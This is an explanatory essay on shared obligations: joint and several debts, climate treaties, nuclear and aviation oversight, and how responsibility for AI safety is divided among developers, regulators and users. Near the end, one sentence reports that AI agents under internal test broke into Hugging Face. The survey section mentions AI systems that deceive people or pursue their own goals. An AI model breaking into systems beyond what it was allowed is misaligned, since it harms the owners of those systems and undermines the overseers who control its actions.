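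3. South cannot pay. North must make all reasonable efforts to recover the money, for example by sending reminders or going to court.
4. If these efforts fail, South's share falls on the other two in proportion to their own shares. North can now claim £45,000 from East.

| | North pays | East pays | South pays | The bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate obligations | £30,000 | £30,000 | £0 | £30,000 |
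| Joint and several obligations | £45,000 | £45,000 | £0 | £0 |

If the yards had agreed on shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, North and East would divide South's £18,000 in the ratio of five to three. North would pay £56,250 in total and East £33,750.

A separate debtor has a duty to contribute to the repayment, while a joint and several debtor has a duty to bring it about. None of the neighbours in The Lake could have had a duty to bring about the fish's rescue, because none could save the fish alone, but any one of the yards might be able to raise £90,000. Philosophers disagree about whether people must take up the slack for others, but a lender can specify in the contract whether debtors must.

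If South is insolvent, North and East have to cover whatever it cannot pay. But if the bank releases South from the debt, they normally owe only the remaining £60,000, and neither can claim anything from South.

A bank can also arrange for a surety, who promises to pay only if the main borrower defaults. The surety's duty is like that of the grandmother who has to look after a child only if the parents cannot.

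### Which rule applies if nobody chose one?

Under the UNIDROIT rules, debtors who owe the same thing are jointly and severally bound unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. Meier (2012), in *Solidary Obligations*, reports that the default is separate obligations in the French, Austrian and Dutch codes, but joint and several obligations in German, Italian and, in substance, English law. The Spanish Civil Code (Spanish Ministry of Justice translation) also makes debts separate unless the contract explicitly provides otherwise.

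Even where joint and several obligations are the default, lawyers make exceptions for large groups. Meier's example is a building contract signed by many future flat owners, each of whom would face ruin if they had to pay for the whole block. Co-insurers of a large factory are another exception, because they share the risk so that none of them has to cover more than it can afford. These exceptions fit Schwenkenbecher's view that members of small groups may have to make up for others who don't do their share, whereas members of large, scattered groups do not.

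The timing of claims between debtors also matters. In most European countries, North can claim from East only after paying the bank, so it has to raise the whole £90,000. German law lets a debtor demand a contribution beforehand. The *ius commune*, the Roman-based law that much of Europe shared before it had national codes, went further and let a debtor insist that the creditor divide the claim among the solvent debtors. North could then have paid the bank £45,000 and left the bank to collect the rest from East. Each yard would still have paid the same amount in the end. Most modern systems have dropped this rule as impractical.

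The choice is less open when people have caused damage than when they have borrowed money. According to Meier, all European legal systems hold each person who caused the same damage liable for all of it, even if they acted independently. The share each finally bears usually depends on how much they contributed to the damage or were at fault. However, countries differ on what to do when many tiny causes add up to a large harm, as with greenhouse gas emissions.

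### When nobody can perform alone

Two contractors who jointly win a contract for a bridge are both obliged to build it. But when one subcontractor shapes the wings of a new aeroplane and another studies its electronics, UNIDROIT does not treat them as debtors of the same obligation. Each is obliged to do only its own work, not to deliver the aeroplane.

Some lawyers recognise a third kind of obligation, which they call joint or communal, for cases that fit neither pattern well. The debtors must perform together, and the creditor can demand performance only from all of them. An example is a string quartet hired by a recording company. The company cannot sensibly demand the whole performance from the cellist, because she cannot play all four parts, but it has little use for only three of them.

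This is the closest of the three kinds to a shared duty to bring about what nobody can bring about alone. It raises the same problem as The Lake when one member defaults. Suppose a quartet agrees to make a recording for €8,000. The cellist walks out, though the other three are ready to play, and the company loses €20,000.

| Rule | What can the company claim from each willing player? | What can it claim from the cellist? |
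|---|---|---|
| Each player promised only her own part | Nothing | €20,000 |
| The players are jointly and severally liable for damages | Up to €20,000, which she can then try to recover | Up to €20,000 |
| The Spanish rule for indivisible obligations | At most €2,000, her share of the price | At least €14,000 |

The first two rows follow an analysis by Marcel Fontaine, a Belgian lawyer who did preparatory work for UNIDROIT's rules. His *Position Paper on Plurality of Obligors and/or Obligees* (2007) explains that joint and several liability would make a flautist liable for the money if the cellist did not play, but would not oblige her to play the cello. The Principles of European Contract Law, an earlier set of model rules, include communal obligations but turn them into joint and several ones once the creditor claims damages. Fontaine quotes Meier's complaint that these rules leave it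 unclear whether someone who was willing to perform must pay for another's refusal.

Under the Spanish code, if what is owed cannot be divided and the debtors are not jointly and severally bound, the creditor must proceed against all of them, and none has to make up for another's insolvency. If one defaults, those who were ready to perform pay no more than their share of the price. This is a sensible compromise, because the players have failed together but most of the cost falls on the one who refused. It is still harsher than Björnsson's view of blame, on which Alice's readiness would clear her completely. But a company can lose money without anyone thinking that the willing players were at fault.

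Fontaine advised UNIDROIT to leave out communal obligations because they were rare, few legal systems recognised them, and the existing kinds of obligation could handle most of the examples. UNIDROIT agreed and mentions them only in its commentary, with the string quartet as the typical case.

### Conduct and result

A contract also has to settle whether a party must succeed or only make an effort. Under UNIDROIT's rule, reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, a party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. Ed, the contractor with a dormitory to finish, has a duty to achieve a specific result, but a detective who agrees to look for a missing child would normally have a duty of best efforts.

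The next article in UNILEX lists factors that help decide which duty applies, including the contract's wording, the price, the task's usual risk and the other party's ability to influence the work. For example, a tutor can hardly promise that a pupil will pass an exam, since the pupil has to do the studying.

International lawyers draw a similar distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, explained it in an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. A state breaches an obligation of result if it doesn't bring about the required result, and an obligation of conduct if it doesn't use all the means at its disposal to pursue the objective. A state that uses all those means has met its obligation of conduct even if the objective isn't achieved.

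An obligation of conduct is therefore a demanding duty to contribute. Meeting it requires using all the means at one's disposal, so a single helpful gesture is not enough. An obligation of result is a duty to bring something about, but the result may be small. For example, the UN climate convention of 1992 requires each state to publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, which is only one small step towards a stable climate.

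The court warned against separating the two duties too sharply. The 1992 convention also requires developed countries to adopt policies to limit their emissions. The court classed this as an obligation of result, but held that adopting a policy as a formality does not fulfil it, because the policy must be capable of achieving the required goal.

### Obligations of conduct when others do nothing

A state may be unable to achieve the objective alone, as Alice is when her neighbours will not stop polluting. The same court dealt with this problem in 2007, when it held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The court reasoned that it was irrelevant whether Serbia's own efforts would have been enough, partly because several states, each doing its duty, might have prevented the genocide together (quoted in Nollkaemper and Jacobs, 2015, *Introduction*).

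This is stricter than Hindriks's view that people have no reason to contribute when success has become impossible. The court considered what the states could have achieved together, not only what Serbia could have achieved given how the others behaved. It didn't need to assume that the states shared a single duty, since each had its own obligation of conduct.

The court ordered no compensation, however, because it found no proof that Serbia's influence would have been enough to prevent the genocide. Nollkaemper and Jacobs find the contrast unsatisfactory, especially for the victims. If pressure from any two of three states would prevent a massacre and all three do nothing, each can truthfully say that its own pressure would not have been enough. If that is a defence against paying compensation, none of them has to pay, although all three broke their obligations. The NESS test would avoid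 this result, because inaction by any two states is sufficient for the massacre to go ahead, and each state belongs to two such pairs.

A court could make one responsible state pay for everything, hold each liable for a part, or hold all of them jointly and severally liable. Nollkaemper and Jacobs say international law gives little guidance on how to choose. Joint and several liability would help the victims most, but for a crime like genocide it might severely stigmatize a state that played only a minor part.

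### The Paris Agreement

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each developed country that joined it its own emissions target. Between 2008 and 2012, 37 states and the European Union were to cut their emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels. These were obligations of result, and they were mostly separate, so Japan's target did not rise if Canada missed its own.

The parties to the Paris Agreement of 2015 share a goal of holding global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but the treaty does not divide the necessary emissions cuts among them. Each state chooses its own "nationally determined contribution" and must submit a new one every five years. The parties resolved at later conferences to pursue the 1.5°C limit, and the court concluded that it had become their agreed primary goal.

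No state has promised to hold the temperature down by itself, and none could. In its 2025 opinion, the court divided what each state does owe into several parts:

- Preparing, communicating and maintaining a contribution is an obligation of result. A state that submits nothing has breached it.
- The content of a contribution is not simply up to the state. Each new one must go further than the last and reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and the contributions of all the parties, taken together, must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.
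- Carrying out the contribution is an obligation of conduct. A state that takes every reasonable measure and still misses its own target has not necessarily breached the treaty.

States must also act with due diligence in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", the American Society of International Law reports. The court called this standard stringent and added that a state's measures must be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal.

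The phrase "taken together" is the hardest part to apply. Suppose three states need to cut 90 million tonnes from their combined annual emissions, and each offers to cut 20 million. Together the offers are 30 million tonnes short, so they are not capable of meeting the goal, but this does not show which state has offered too little. Deciding that also requires a scheme for dividing the work, as Schulz argued about collective duties in general. The court named relevant considerations, such as a state's past emissions, level of development and national circumstances, but gave no formula. A judge could still find against a state whose offer was too low under every reasonable scheme.

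The treaty also doesn't make the other states liable for the missing 30 million tonnes. But they have to review their collective progress every five years and take the results into account in their next contributions. If those contributions must again be capable of meeting the goal together, one state's default may leave the rest with more to do. Arguably, though, due diligence requires only each state's own highest possible ambition, so a state already doing its utmost has nothing to add. The opinion doesn't clearly settle this.

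Other states can at least object to the default. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, a law firm's summary of the opinion, notes that states owe their climate obligations to the international community as a whole, so a state can complain even if it is not the one that suffers most. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but the court held that all states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. The opinion is not binding, though national and international courts may follow its reasoning.

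### Nuclear operators and their regulators

The parties to the climate treaties are all states, apart from the European Union. Safety regimes usually involve two unequal parties: a company that controls a dangerous activity and a regulator that supervises it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) assigns the prime responsibility for safety to the person or organisation responsible for the facility or activity that creates the radiation risk. For a nuclear power station, this is the licensed operator, which keeps that responsibility for the lifetime of the plant and cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have responsibilities of their own. Under the agency's more detailed standards, complying with the regulator's rules does not relieve the operator of its prime responsibility, so an operator that knows of a danger the rules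 do not cover still has to deal with it.

Under the second principle, governments must set up a legal framework and a regulator that is independent of the operators. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, issues licences, inspects plants and enforces the rules, if necessary by ordering a reactor to shut down. It needs enough legal power, money and expertise to do this. It leaves running the reactor to the operator's staff, who are there every day and know the plant best. If it made their decisions for them, it would later have to inspect its own work.

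So the operator is responsible for the outcome, and the regulator contributes by making sure that the operator does its job. But even the operator does not have to guarantee the outcome. The principles call for all practical efforts to prevent accidents and for the highest level of safety that can reasonably be achieved. This is close to van de Poel and Sand's standard for the director of a transport company, who has to ensure safety in normal circumstances.

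The law is stricter about paying for an accident. Under the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage of 1963, the operator is liable without proof of fault, and victims generally cannot claim from anyone else, such as the manufacturer of a faulty valve. This is the opposite of joint and several liability. Victims know whom to sue but have only one defendant, so the convention also requires operators to carry insurance. The state must cover any shortfall in the insurance up to a fixed limit, much like a surety.

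The state is also responsible in other cases where no one else is. Governments must control radioactive sources that have no responsible owner, including lost and abandoned ones. Under a separate convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, responsibility passes to the state if there is no licence holder or other responsible party.

An operator and its regulators can both fail in their duties at the same time. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that the operator, TEPCO, and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power there. One of the regulators belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. The commission described collusion between the government, the regulators and the company, and called the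 accident man-made. That year Japan created a more independent regulator, and the state took control of TEPCO by investing ¥1 trillion so that the company could keep compensating victims and cleaning up.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation law divides responsibility for safety in a similar way. *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire on a Boeing 707 that killed most of the people on board. The Supreme Court explained that the manufacturer and the airline have a duty to ensure that an aircraft meets the safety rules, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) polices their compliance, partly through spot checks. The Court held that the victims' families and the airline could not sue the government for certifying the aircraft.

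The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. The law allows it to delegate some of this work to private people, and since 2009 Boeing has had an organisation of its own employees who examine and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, this organisation had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office supervising it had fewer than 50. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers, even though they were acting for the regulator.

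The MAX had a new system called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

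Several official investigations examined how the aircraft had passed certification. Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that key FAA engineers did not know about this change. The FAA had also delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on, including the safety assessment of the flight controls. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

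A committee of the House of Representatives blamed both Boeing and the FAA in its final report of September 2020. The committee found that Boeing had made faulty assumptions and concealed important information. In a simulator test in 2012, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient. It also took the MAX's compliance with the regulations as evidence that the regulatory system was itself defective.

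Indonesian investigators also found that Lion Air's maintenance had been poor and that a repair shop in Florida had supplied a badly calibrated sensor. As with the pairs of polluters in The Lake, it took several failures together to cause the crash. But they were not equally important, because Boeing could have made the other failures harmless by designing MCAS to compare two sensors.

After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, and Boeing began work on new software. An FAA analysis from December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA let the planes keep flying. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, before the FAA did so on 13 March. Foreign regulators normally rely heavily on the FAA's approval of American aircraft,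 but each can ban them from its own airspace, so they did not have to wait for the FAA to act.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It did not abolish delegation, but it changed the terms:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees who will act on its behalf, and the manufacturer may not interfere with their work.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and face penalties if they conceal one.
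- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions on critical systems.
- Manufacturers must run a formal programme for finding and reducing risks across the company.

These reforms leave Boeing responsible for making the aircraft safe. They mainly make the FAA's contribution less dependent on Boeing's good conduct, because a regulator cannot make up for a company's failure if it does not know about it.

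The FAA can also take back work it has delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that declare each new MAX fit to fly, and had its own inspectors issue them instead. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing had left out four bolts. No one died, but the FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed the blowout mainly on Boeing's failure to train and supervise its workers, and named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

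## Who is expected to make AI safe?

In nuclear power, the operator has the prime responsibility for safety, and the regulator makes sure the operator does its job. The division of responsibility is less clear for artificial intelligence. One company trains a general-purpose model, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Other companies build products on the model, and millions of people use them. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the cause may lie in how the developer trained the model, how a clinic set it up or what the patient typed.

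### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 rated environmental harm and 163 rated lack of transparency.

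For each risk, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose models got a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance bodies, which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, got a median of 4 or 5 for most risks. Users and other people affected by AI got at most a 3, although the experts thought them highly or extremely vulnerable to almost every risk. One expert explained that affected people have neither the agency nor the leverage to reduce the risks.

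Saeri and colleagues counted the experts as agreeing on a rating if at least 90% of them were within one point of the median and most chose the median itself. By this standard, the experts agreed on how responsible developers were for most risks. They agreed much less about who was moderately responsible. On discrimination, for example, one expert wanted to hold users more responsible than developers, arguing that if knife makers were held responsible for stabbings, they would make blunt knives. The same expert thought that companies providing computing power could not be responsible unless everyone gave up their privacy. Another thought those companies were highly responsible because they control which models and bias checks their customers can get, and at what price.

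More data would not settle most of these disputes. Saeri and colleagues point out that whether a cloud company should be responsible for what its customers' AI systems do is largely a question about values. The ratings may also depend on who responded. Of the 227 experts who named the type of organisation they worked for, only nine worked for leading AI companies and twelve for governments, so the high ratings for developers and governments came mainly from people who worked for neither.

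### Can two actors both be primarily responsible?

The experts rated each actor separately and could give several of them a 5, although "primarily" normally refers to one party. Separate ratings avoid treating responsibility as a fixed amount to divide, which Kaiserman calls the pie fallacy. But they don't specify what two actors with the same top rating are supposed to do.

Developers and governance bodies plausibly each have the main responsibility for a different part of the work, rather than each owing the whole result as joint and several debtors do. Either of two debtors may be able to repay a loan alone, but no developer can control its competitors' models and no regulator trains the models it supervises. The experts' comments also suggest this division. One gave developers a top rating because they decide how a model is designed, while another said that governance bodies must protect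 the public by making and enforcing rules.

The rating also combines three things, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as an actor's obligation to lead efforts against a risk, its capability to address the risk, and its causal influence on the harm. Suppose a regulator deserves a 5 for obligation, a 3 for capability and a 1 for causal influence. An expert who thinks obligation matters most will give it a 5 overall, and one who takes the average will give it a 3. So two experts could give different ratings even if they agree on everything the regulator should do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive.

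The survey defined even the part about obligation in terms of effort, as the extent to which an actor should "proactively lead or initiate efforts to address the risk". This is a demanding duty to contribute, but a developer could lead every effort against a risk and still fail to prevent the harm. So a rating of 5 does not show that an expert thought anyone had a duty to make AI safe.

The experts' forecasts suggest that such a duty might be hard to fulfil. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, at 21.5% over five years if nobody took further precautions, and at about 12% if companies and governments took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On Björnsson's analysis, when agents might well fail even if they all cared enough,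 their duty is at most to try. But people who cared enough might do more than is cost-effective, given what is at stake, and the survey did not cover which measures would work. Perhaps developers and governments could avoid the danger by not building certain systems.

Saeri and colleagues see strengths and weaknesses in spreading responsibility widely. If a developer's safeguards fail, a hospital using the model may still catch the mistake. But sharing responsibility among many actors can also mean that nobody acts on it, which they call an accountability sink. They also worry that developers and governments may fail together, because competition gives developers a reason to press for weaker rules. They conclude that developers and governments should keep the primary responsibility, with everyone else adding layers of protection.

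### A result or a list of measures?

For *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed people at companies, research institutions, parliaments, think tanks and campaign groups who influence AI's development. They define forward-looking responsibility as the obligation to see to it that a particular state of affairs comes about. Taken literally, this is a duty to bring about an outcome. But several interviewees thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would require.

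The two ways of thinking are compatible, since a company that has to make a model safe must still decide which tests to run. They differ when the list of tests turns out to be incomplete. Suppose a developer has promised to test a model for ten dangerous abilities and then discovers an eleventh. It has more to do if it was responsible for the model's safety, but not if it was responsible only for the ten tests.

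Hedlund and Persson also found that the experts regarded influence as an important basis for assigning responsibility. This view fits the high ratings for developers in the Delphi study, and the principle that "ought" implies "can" gives it some support. But a developer can have more influence than anyone else and still not have enough to ensure the outcome. A developer with a large market share may have a duty to contribute a lot to AI safety without having a duty to make AI as a whole safe.

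### What do citizens and users owe?

Individuals can avoid apps that sell their data, learn how their police force uses AI, and object if it adopts a biased system. How much of this they have a duty to do depends partly on how one divides the work. If the most able should do the most, large companies and powerful governments should do nearly all of it. The same is usually true if one divides the work to be most effective, because a new rule at a large AI company can change more than thousands of customers can.

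Dividing responsibility equally looks unrealistic when people have such unequal knowledge, money and power. Involving people who have had little say so far may still help, since they may notice harms that others miss, and the benefits of AI may then reach more people. But they need influence as well as responsibility. It would be absurd to make nurses responsible for the safe use of a diagnostic system and forbid them to override it. If fairness requires nurses to take a larger part, the hospital may have to train them and let them make real decisions.

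In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues that everyone shares a responsibility to examine how people develop and use AI. On this view, being responsible includes being able to justify one's actions to those they affect. Buddeberg adopts the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that people who can discuss their problems together are jointly responsible for discovering them, discussing them and making sure that someone works on solving them. This responsibility comes before any particular job, such as testing a model. It also covers the rules themselves, since a company can follow an unjust rule.

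Buddeberg's main examples are about justice rather than accidents. Workers in East Africa and South-East Asia label the data that companies use to train AI systems, often for very low pay and on short contracts. Following Young, Buddeberg holds that even these workers share the responsibility for changing their conditions. They have little power individually and need help from unions, consumers and governments, but they know what is wrong and have a strong reason to act. This view is compatible with the Delphi experts' low ratings for affected people, if those ratings mean only that others should do more.

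Apel's version of this shared responsibility covers solving problems as well as finding them, which sounds like a duty to bring about an outcome. But Buddeberg mostly describes an examination that has to continue as the technology changes, so people may never finish it. Buddeberg also says that the duty to fight injustice does not depend solely or mainly on the likelihood of success.

This seems to contradict Hindriks, who thinks people have no reason to contribute when success is impossible. But the two may disagree less than it seems, because Buddeberg adds that collective action can at least help to stop injustices from growing and keep people aware of them. A protest may have a good chance of doing that even if it has little chance of reforming the industry.

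When a responsibility belongs to everyone, it can easily happen that no one is held accountable for it. If all citizens have to make sure that someone is checking AI systems, each may assume that others are already doing so. Apel answers that people can set up institutions to do the work, and Buddeberg gives the European Union's AI Office as an example. Citizens would still have to notice if the office did its job badly.

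### Reporting a problem without having to solve it

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, start with harm for which there may be no suitable person to hold liable under existing law. In one of their cases, a self-learning drone crashes to avoid a passenger aircraft and injures someone on the ground. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the manufacturer can say the drone did exactly what it should have done. The victim may get nothing, although several people chose to build and fly the drone and benefited from it.

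Custers and colleagues argue that design, deployment and use overlap. A self-learning system keeps changing after it is sold, partly because of what its users do, and no one has complete control over it. They mainly propose that everyone involved be liable unless they can prove they had no control at all, and that those who are liable pay in proportion to the control they had.

Custers and colleagues call this shared responsibility, but each party answers only for its own part, so the duty itself is not shared. If the drone's manufacturer is bankrupt, the victim loses the manufacturer's share. Under joint and several liability, the other parties would have to cover it. They admit that victims face another difficulty, since suing ten parties can cost far more than suing one.

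In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system had caused harm. If a victim showed that a company had been at fault, a court could in some cases presume that the fault had led to the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. Custers and colleagues welcomed the proposal, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. In discussing how to prevent harm, Custers and colleagues distinguish identifying a risk from responding to it. An engineer who notices that making a product will damage the environment may be unable to change the process, but she should still warn those who can. This is an example of a duty to contribute. She fulfils it by giving a proper warning, even if her managers ignore it.

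If ten people report a fault and nobody has to repair it, all ten can fulfil their duty to report while the fault remains. So somebody must also have a duty to respond to reports. Custers and colleagues note that companies often have no good way for people to raise problems.

They also suggest that those who develop, deploy and use AI should have fiduciary duties, like those a lawyer owes a client. A fiduciary must be loyal to someone else and take great care of their interests. This would be stricter than an ordinary duty of care, but it would not require success, since a loyal and careful lawyer can lose a case. It is unclear to whom a developer should be loyal when its users want something that endangers other people.

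### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and divides duties among the companies that provide AI, the organisations that deploy it and the authorities. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

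| Who has the duty? | What must they do? | Result or contribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data | Small results that contribute to safety |
| Providers of the most powerful models | Also test the model, assess and mitigate large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model adequately secure | Mostly a contribution |
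| Providers of high-risk systems | Reduce the risks until those that remain are acceptable, and correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules | A limited result |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and report dangers | A contribution |
| The Commission and national authorities | Supervise companies and enforce the rules | A contribution |

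The duty to report an incident is a duty to achieve a result, since a company either files the report or doesn't. But filing a report, like publishing a state's emissions inventory, is a very small result compared with the larger goal, which here is the safety of AI. The duty to mitigate risks is more substantial, because a developer cannot meet it by describing a danger and doing nothing. Still, mitigating a risk only means reducing it, and the Act does not set a level of safety that every powerful model must reach. A voluntary code of practice goes further, because developers who sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable.

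The rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring safety itself, but they require only that risk be acceptable, which is compatible with some accidents. Buddeberg observes that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights and promote innovation. A law with both aims will probably tolerate some risk.

Deployers have a version of the engineer's duty to warn. A hospital that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system, but it doesn't have to repair the software. The provider must then investigate and fix the problem, so the hospital's warning goes to someone who has a duty to act on it, provided that the rules apply to the system.

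The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand changes to it and, if necessary, restrict it or take it off the European market. The Act gives the Commission these powers but does not require it to guarantee that no dangerous model will reach the public.

### American laws and promises

The United States has no comparable federal law. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models, according to *AI Legislative Status*, a summary by the law firm Buchanan. In September, the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

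Some states have binding rules. Tam, in *United States*, reports that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks (plans for assessing and controlling severe risks) and to report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a wider consensus that companies should adopt and publish such frameworks.

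These plans resemble the national contributions under the Paris Agreement, because each company largely decides what to put in its own. The countries' contributions must together be capable of meeting the temperature goal, but California does not ask whether the companies' plans would together be enough to keep AI safe. A company could publish its plan, follow it and report every incident even if the plan was inadequate.

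### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who evaluates the models? | How far does it go towards requiring safety? |
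|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act consists mostly of duties to contribute to AI safety. The version that its sponsors introduced in July would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and undergo outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). These requirements would vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July version would also give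 the government a stronger power, allowing the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's development of AI if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

In a press release published by Capitol Releases, one supporter, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, calls for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". A verifier that had to pay when a model it approved caused harm would have a strong reason to look beyond the paperwork. But it might also refuse to approve anything new, and it would be responsible for a model that another company had designed.

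The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, which is different from a duty to make the model safe. A developer that could not satisfy the regulator would have to keep the model off the market. It could always do that, even if nobody knew how to make the model safe, so the requirement is compatible with the principle that "ought" implies "can". But approval before release does not by itself prevent accidents inside the company.

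In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would cover only systems offered to outside customers, and only incidents outside structured tests. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

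The SAFE AI Act would cover more, since government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The regulator could limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. A developer could have to pay for harm even if its model had passed the tests, which would give it a reason to care about the outcome as well as the procedure. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three, but warn that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

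Even the SAFE AI Act would require only that each model meet certain standards, not that a company make AI safe. A model could meet poor standards and still be dangerous, just as the Boeing 737 MAX complied with flawed regulations. Liability would then make the developer pay for some of the harm, but the payment would not prevent it.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed something closer to a duty to bring about an outcome. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her framework for licensing AI companies, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would give them a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. Read literally, "prevent" requires a company to succeed. A company can prevent its own model from causing harm, if necessary by never building it, but it may be unable to prevent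 a systemic risk that arises from several companies' models together, or from a rival's model alone. In that case, a court would probably have to interpret the duty as one to take every reasonable precaution.

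## What does one AI developer owe when it cannot make AI safe alone?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had moved the start of a new model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building such a model, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an AP story, the company wanted to strengthen its security and improve the model's alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as people intend.

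A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. So a company can make what looks like a real sacrifice and barely change the outcome. Whether Anthropic has then done what it owes depends on whether it owes a contribution or a result.

### How six weeks became three days

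The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI progress might accelerate as AI does more of the research. The model belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. The estimate assumes that Anthropic postpones a pretraining run but continues its research and development. Its researchers can keep improving their methods with the AI models they already have, and the January run will presumably benefit. Anthropic would therefore recover all but about 5% to 7% of the 42 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

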